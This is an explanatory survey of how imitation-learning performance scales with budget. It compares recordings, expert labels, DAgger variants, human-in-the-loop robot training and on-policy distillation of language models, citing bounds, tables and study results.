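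## How much better does a policy get as the budget grows?

Recordings, labels and practice all cost something, so anyone with a fixed budget has to decide how much of each to buy.

### The price of a label

Li and Zhang count a recorded state-action pair as 1 unit of the budget and a label as C units. Their algorithm STAGGER is a version of DAgger that uses one label per episode. The learner runs its latest policy, gets the expert's action for one randomly chosen state from the episode, and immediately updates the policy.

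If the expert is deterministic and its policy is in Π, then with probability at least 1 − δ, N labels give

$$J(\pi_E)-J(\hat\pi)\;\le\;\mu H\,\frac{\log|\Pi|+2\log(1/\delta)}{N}$$

where μ is the recoverability. With n recorded episodes and a total reward of at most R, behaviour cloning's gap is on the order of R log|Π|/n. The price of N labels would buy CN/H recordings, so at equal cost cloning's bound is RH log|Π|/(CN). H and log|Π| appear in both bounds and cancel, so labels have the better guarantee if C is well below R/μ.

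Suppose the budget is 20,000 units, a drive has 100 steps worth 1 point each, and a slip costs 5 points when the expert takes over. With a million policies, and leaving out δ and constants, the bounds are:

| Purchase | Quantity | Bound on the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Recordings only | 200 drives | 6.9 points |
| Labels only, C = 2 | 10,000 labels | 0.7 points |
| Labels only, C = 40 | 500 labels | 13.8 points |

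The two options are equally worthwhile at C = 20. On the cliff road, R/μ is about 1, so labels never have a clear advantage.

Foster and colleagues' lower bound still holds, because it counts the episodes in which the expert gives any feedback. Li and Zhang also analyse a version of DAgger in which the expert labels whole episodes, and its guarantee is only as good as cloning's. All H labels from one episode describe the behaviour of a single policy, whereas the policy can improve between labels when the expert gives only one per episode.

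### Buying some of each

WARM-STAGGER, their mixed method, first discards every policy that contradicts the recordings and then asks for labels. Its guarantee is roughly the smaller of the two separate bounds. (When one policy covers all steps, the part that comes from recordings can be up to H times weaker than cloning's own guarantee, although Li and Zhang suspect that a better proof would remove this factor.)

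Recordings can also reduce the number of labels needed. In the example with C = 2, suppose half the budget goes to 100 recorded drives, and these rule out all but a thousand of the million policies. That halves the logarithm, so the 5,000 labels from the other half of the budget give the same 0.7-point bound as 10,000 labels without recordings.

Li and Zhang also construct a task where combining recordings and labels works far better than using either alone. A car drives along a cliff edge, where any wrong action is fatal. Occasionally it drifts onto a safe slope, where a wrong action takes it to a rest area that it can't leave without knowing the right action. The expert never enters the rest area, so recordings don't show the way out. A learner that relies on labels alone keeps going over the cliff before it has learned the right actions along the edge.

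With S states, both cloning with about S recorded episodes and STAGGER with about HS labels can still fall short of the expert by an amount on the order of H. WARM-STAGGER matches the expert with about S/H recorded episodes and a few labels. It learns about the cliff edge from the recordings and how to leave the rest area from the labels. In a simulation with 1,000 slope states, cloning improved slowly even after its recordings covered 80% of them. With only 200 recorded pairs, WARM-STAGGER still had to explore the edge before it could reach the slope safely.

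Li and Zhang designed that task to favour a mixture, so their tests on four simulated walking and running tasks are better evidence of what to expect. STAGGER matched or beat cloning on several of these tasks with half as many labelled states. At C = 2, a suitable mixture did better than either pure method on all four. Li and Zhang tried taking an eighth, a quarter or half of the labelled states from recordings, and the best share varied, so someone with a new task wouldn't know it in advance.

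These comparisons assume that the amount of practice doesn't matter, as Li and Zhang state. Every STAGGER label takes a new episode of up to 1,000 steps, so 1,200 labels can take 1.2 million steps, or 33 hours at ten steps a second. Labelling 50 states per episode would take only 24 episodes, and Li and Zhang report comparable results from batches of that size in earlier work. Labelling whole episodes was often worse than cloning, because it used labels on long stretches of poor early driving.

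### A better expert or more interaction?

If the expert is a program, the budget can also go toward a better one. In *Imitation Learning for Combinatorial Optimisation under Uncertainty*, Gawas, Legrain and Rousseau (2026) trained a small network to book patients at a clinic with four physicians. About 100 people call one at a time, and the urgent cases tend to call late. The penalty is 200 points for turning away an urgent patient, 50 for turning away a routine one, and less for assigning someone to a physician they didn't prefer.

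The experts were optimisation programs that differed in what they knew about future calls. One saw all of them, one planned for a single possible future, and the others planned for several sampled futures at once. Each expert labelled about 400,000 states from 4,000 episodes, either in one batch or over 400 rounds of DAgger.

| Expert | Cost, one batch | Training hours | Cost, DAgger | Training hours |
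|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sees all future calls | 2,137 | 0.5 | 1,957 | 13.5 |
| Plans for one future | 1,962 | 1 | 1,943 | 18.3 |
| Plans for 5 futures | 1,758 | 3.8 | 1,748 | 17.0 |
| Plans for 30 futures | 1,679 | 23.7 | 1,674 | 45.2 |

DAgger reduced the cost by 8.5% with the expert that knew which urgent calls were coming and by less than 1% with the others. That expert keeps room for urgent calls, so its recordings rarely include decisions made when the clinic is nearly full. DAgger adds those situations to the training data, but the expert has to make a new plan in every state the learner reaches, so training took 27 times as long.

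Planning for five futures was a better use of time than those 13.5 hours. It took 3.8 hours in one batch and gave a much better policy with no interaction. Gawas and colleagues caution that late urgent calls may favour experts that plan for uncertainty, and this is a single synthetic problem. Still, the hours in the table include the expert's computation, which many comparisons leave out.

### Hours on a real robot

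Robot studies usually measure a budget in hours of supervised practice. HiL-SERL, which combines demonstrations, human corrections and reinforcement learning, has become the standard baseline. *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2024) introduced HiL-SERL and compared it with HG-DAgger, using the same amount of human demonstrations and corrections for both. HiL-SERL's success rate climbed to 100% while human interventions fell to zero. HG-DAgger's success rate fluctuated and did not reliably improve with more training. HiL-SERL also learned from a reward for completing the task, so it had more information than HG-DAgger for the same human effort.

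The benefit of more training time depends heavily on the task. In experiments in *Res-HIL* (2026), HiL-SERL's success rate rose from 90% after ten minutes to 100% by the end of training on one insertion task, and from 30% to 94% on another. On two cable-handling tasks, it was zero at both points. Res-HIL, which learns adjustments to a pretrained policy, reached 92% on one of the cable tasks within ten minutes, though that time doesn't include the work of producing the pretrained policy.

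*HiL-ResRL* (2026) describes a similar method that brought three real tasks above 90% success in 40 to 90 minutes of practice. Human corrections also cut safety incidents during training from 15 to 2. On a harder assembly task, the method in *Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) reached 62.5% in 122 minutes, while HiL-SERL reached 10% in 140. Over five tasks, average training time fell from 80.7 to 63.0 minutes.

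More demonstrations may add little once practice begins. AutoSERL, the automated method that Liu describes, uses one demonstration instead of the 20 that HiL-SERL started with. On five of six tasks, it reached 100% success in no more training time than HiL-SERL. But AutoSERL also replaces the human's corrections with automatic ones, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of using fewer demonstrations.

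In all these studies, the new method's developers ran HiL-SERL themselves, on tasks they had chosen. Success rates during training can also be misleading. *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* points out that earlier work counted an episode as a success even if a person had helped. If a policy succeeds alone in 40% of episodes and the operator rescues three-quarters of the other episodes, the recorded success rate is 85%. Ankile and colleagues report successes with and without help separately, along with the operator's hours.

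### When the expert is a language model

A language model can label another model's work without getting tired. In *on-policy distillation*, a small student model writes an answer, and a larger teacher model gives its own probabilities for the next token at every point in that answer. This is interactive imitation, since the teacher labels states that the student reached. In the off-policy version, the student trains on answers that the teacher wrote, as in behaviour cloning. Both minimise

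$$\mathbb E_{y\sim\rho}\Big[\frac1L\sum_{t=1}^{L}D\big(\pi_S(\cdot\mid y_{<t}),\,\pi_T(\cdot\mid y_{<t})\big)\Big]$$

where y is an answer of L tokens, π_S and π_T are the student's and teacher's probabilities for the next token, and D measures how far apart they are. The only difference is whether the student or the teacher writes the answers, which is what ρ stands for.

These labels are quick to get but still take computation. According to *PowerOPD* (2026), scoring a batch of 32 answers takes about 255 trillion operations for a teacher with 4 billion parameters, while one pass through a student with 0.6 billion takes about 31 trillion. *Fast and Effective On-policy Distillation from Reasoning Prefixes* (2026) estimates the total computation for an answer as one training update for the student, two further student passes and one teacher pass. If an update takes as much computation as about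 three student passes, a common rule of thumb, the teacher accounts for over 60% of the total.

In Li and Zhang's terms, C is close to 1 before counting reuse, because a teacher needs about as many operations to score a token as to write one. But a student can train on stored teacher answers many times, while its own answers go out of date as it changes. If it trains on each stored answer five times, a fresh label effectively takes five times as much compute per use as a stored one.

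### Equal steps and equal computing

Zhao, Xin and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling KL and Trajectories*, trained a 0.6-billion-parameter student on mathematics and varied only who wrote the training text. With equal numbers of training steps, students that learned from their own text scored 1.8 points higher on average. The advantage was 3.55 points when training used up to 4,096 tokens per answer. Together, these figures imply almost no advantage in the runs that stopped at 128 tokens. The theory would predict this pattern, because errors have more time to compound in a long answer.

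With equal computing, students could do better by learning from stored teacher text than from text they generate themselves. Students that learned from stored teacher text reached 38–40% on a mathematics test with substantially less computing than students that generated their own. But this comparison used the 128-token setting, where the student's own text had little advantage. It is also most relevant to people who already have the teacher's text and probabilities.

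In *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026) found almost no difference between training on the student's own text and training on the teacher's, even with equal steps. For students with about 1 billion parameters, the best average accuracy over three reasoning tasks was 72% with the student's text and 73% with the teacher's. The choice of D mattered more. Accuracy was 71–73% in every setting with *forward KL*, which penalises the student for missing tokens the teacher considers likely, but ranged from 35% to 72% with *reverse KL*, which penalises it for choosing tokens the teacher considers unlikely.

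Zhao and colleagues found reverse KL the more accurate of the two, so the choice isn't settled. Their learning rate was at least 20 times lower, which may explain the disagreement, since Piskorz and colleagues found reverse KL very sensitive to the learning rate.

Learning from its own text did raise the student's accuracy by 10–15% on harder versions of an arithmetic task, but the gain did not reliably last through later reinforcement learning. The teacher's answers in the main tests were also short, averaging 94 to 135 tokens. On a task where they averaged 622 tokens, a student that learned from its own text did best, but Piskorz and colleagues ran each setting only once.

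On-policy distillation can also help a student that has already learned much from teacher text. In *Breaking the Tokenizer Barrier*, Niu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) first trained students on 400,000 teacher answers. On-policy distillation then raised one student's average over six benchmarks from 35.1 to 40.7. They report that it also used compute significantly more efficiently than training on teacher answers.

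### A few steps from the teacher

A teacher can also take over partway through a task. *A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* (2026) tests this with language models that search for information, explore simulated households or work at a command line. The student starts a task, the teacher takes over at a random step, and the student then trains on what the teacher did. The study counts everything the teacher produced, including work the researchers later discarded.

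On the command-line tasks, using up to ten times as many full demonstrations raised the starting student's score by about 2 points. Adding 760 continuations of at most three steps raised it by 7.7 points, and the teacher cost was 83% lower than for the best student trained only on demonstrations. The test had only 70 tasks, so the true gain could be anywhere from about 2 to 14 points. On the search tasks, two-step continuations beat the best demonstrations-only student by half a point at 20% lower cost. In the simulated households, the advantage of continuations was too small to distinguish from chance.

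The first step of a takeover costs the most because the teacher has to read everything the student has done so far. Each later step adds little to the cost. On the command-line tasks, letting the teacher continue for up to three steps instead of one raised the cost by 11% and the score by 7.8 points. A single price C per label doesn't account for this difference between steps. Choosing where to intervene also helps. Having the teacher continue only the student's failed attempts reduced teacher costs by 30% on the search tasks and 42% on the household tasks.

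In a separate household test, training on brief teacher takeovers reached 77.2% success in unfamiliar homes after 0.67 hours on one H100 GPU. On-policy distillation peaked at 72.9% during a 9.9-hour run. Distillation used reverse KL, while training on takeovers amounts to forward KL, so the timing of the teacher's help may not fully explain the gap.

The 0.67 hours don't include the reinforcement learning that had produced the teacher. *Unpacking the Compute Efficiency of Strong-to-Weak OPD against GRPO* (2026) shows how large such an omission can be. It describes training specialist teachers with GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, and then distilling them into one student. With four specialists, distillation added 8% to the computing already used to train them. Someone who doesn't already have the teachers would therefore do nearly all of the computing before distillation starts.

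### Why returns flatten

A curve may level off because the learner has seen too few kinds of situation. This is probably what happened on the command-line tasks, where full demonstrations had almost stopped helping but a few hundred labels in states the student itself reached still helped. Li and Zhang's rest area is the extreme case, because no number of recordings would include it.

In the clinic, gains began to level off after about 250 rounds of DAgger, or 2,500 episodes. Gawas and colleagues think the learner had by then seen most of the relevant situations. But performance levelled off at different points for different experts. Without interaction, the policy trained on the expert that saw the future scored 459 points worse than the one trained on 30 sampled futures. DAgger narrowed that gap by 180 points. Much of the rest probably comes from misspecification, which more labels from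 that expert wouldn't fix, because the learner can't base its decisions on calls it hasn't received.

Poor labels can also limit how good a policy gets. Gawas and colleagues varied how close to optimal the 30-future expert's plans had to be before the solver could stop.

| Solver's tolerance | Policy's cost | Training hours |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,671 | 99.4 |
| 2% | 1,674 | 45.2 |
| 5% | 1,687 | 29.8 |
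| 10% | 1,716 | 26.0 |

Halving the tolerance from 2% to 1% more than doubled the training time for almost no gain, while raising it from 5% to 10% saved less than four hours and made the policy noticeably worse. *A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* found a similar problem with long takeovers. On the search tasks, dropping everything after the teacher's third step removed under 2% of the text from failed attempts but raised accuracy by a third of a point, probably because a long takeover often means the teacher itself was struggling.

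The best expert also depends on how long training can run. For the first three hours of training in the clinic, the expert that planned for five futures gave the best policy, because it was faster and could label more states. Over the next three hours, planning for 15 futures did better than planning for 30, and the slowest expert moved ahead only later.
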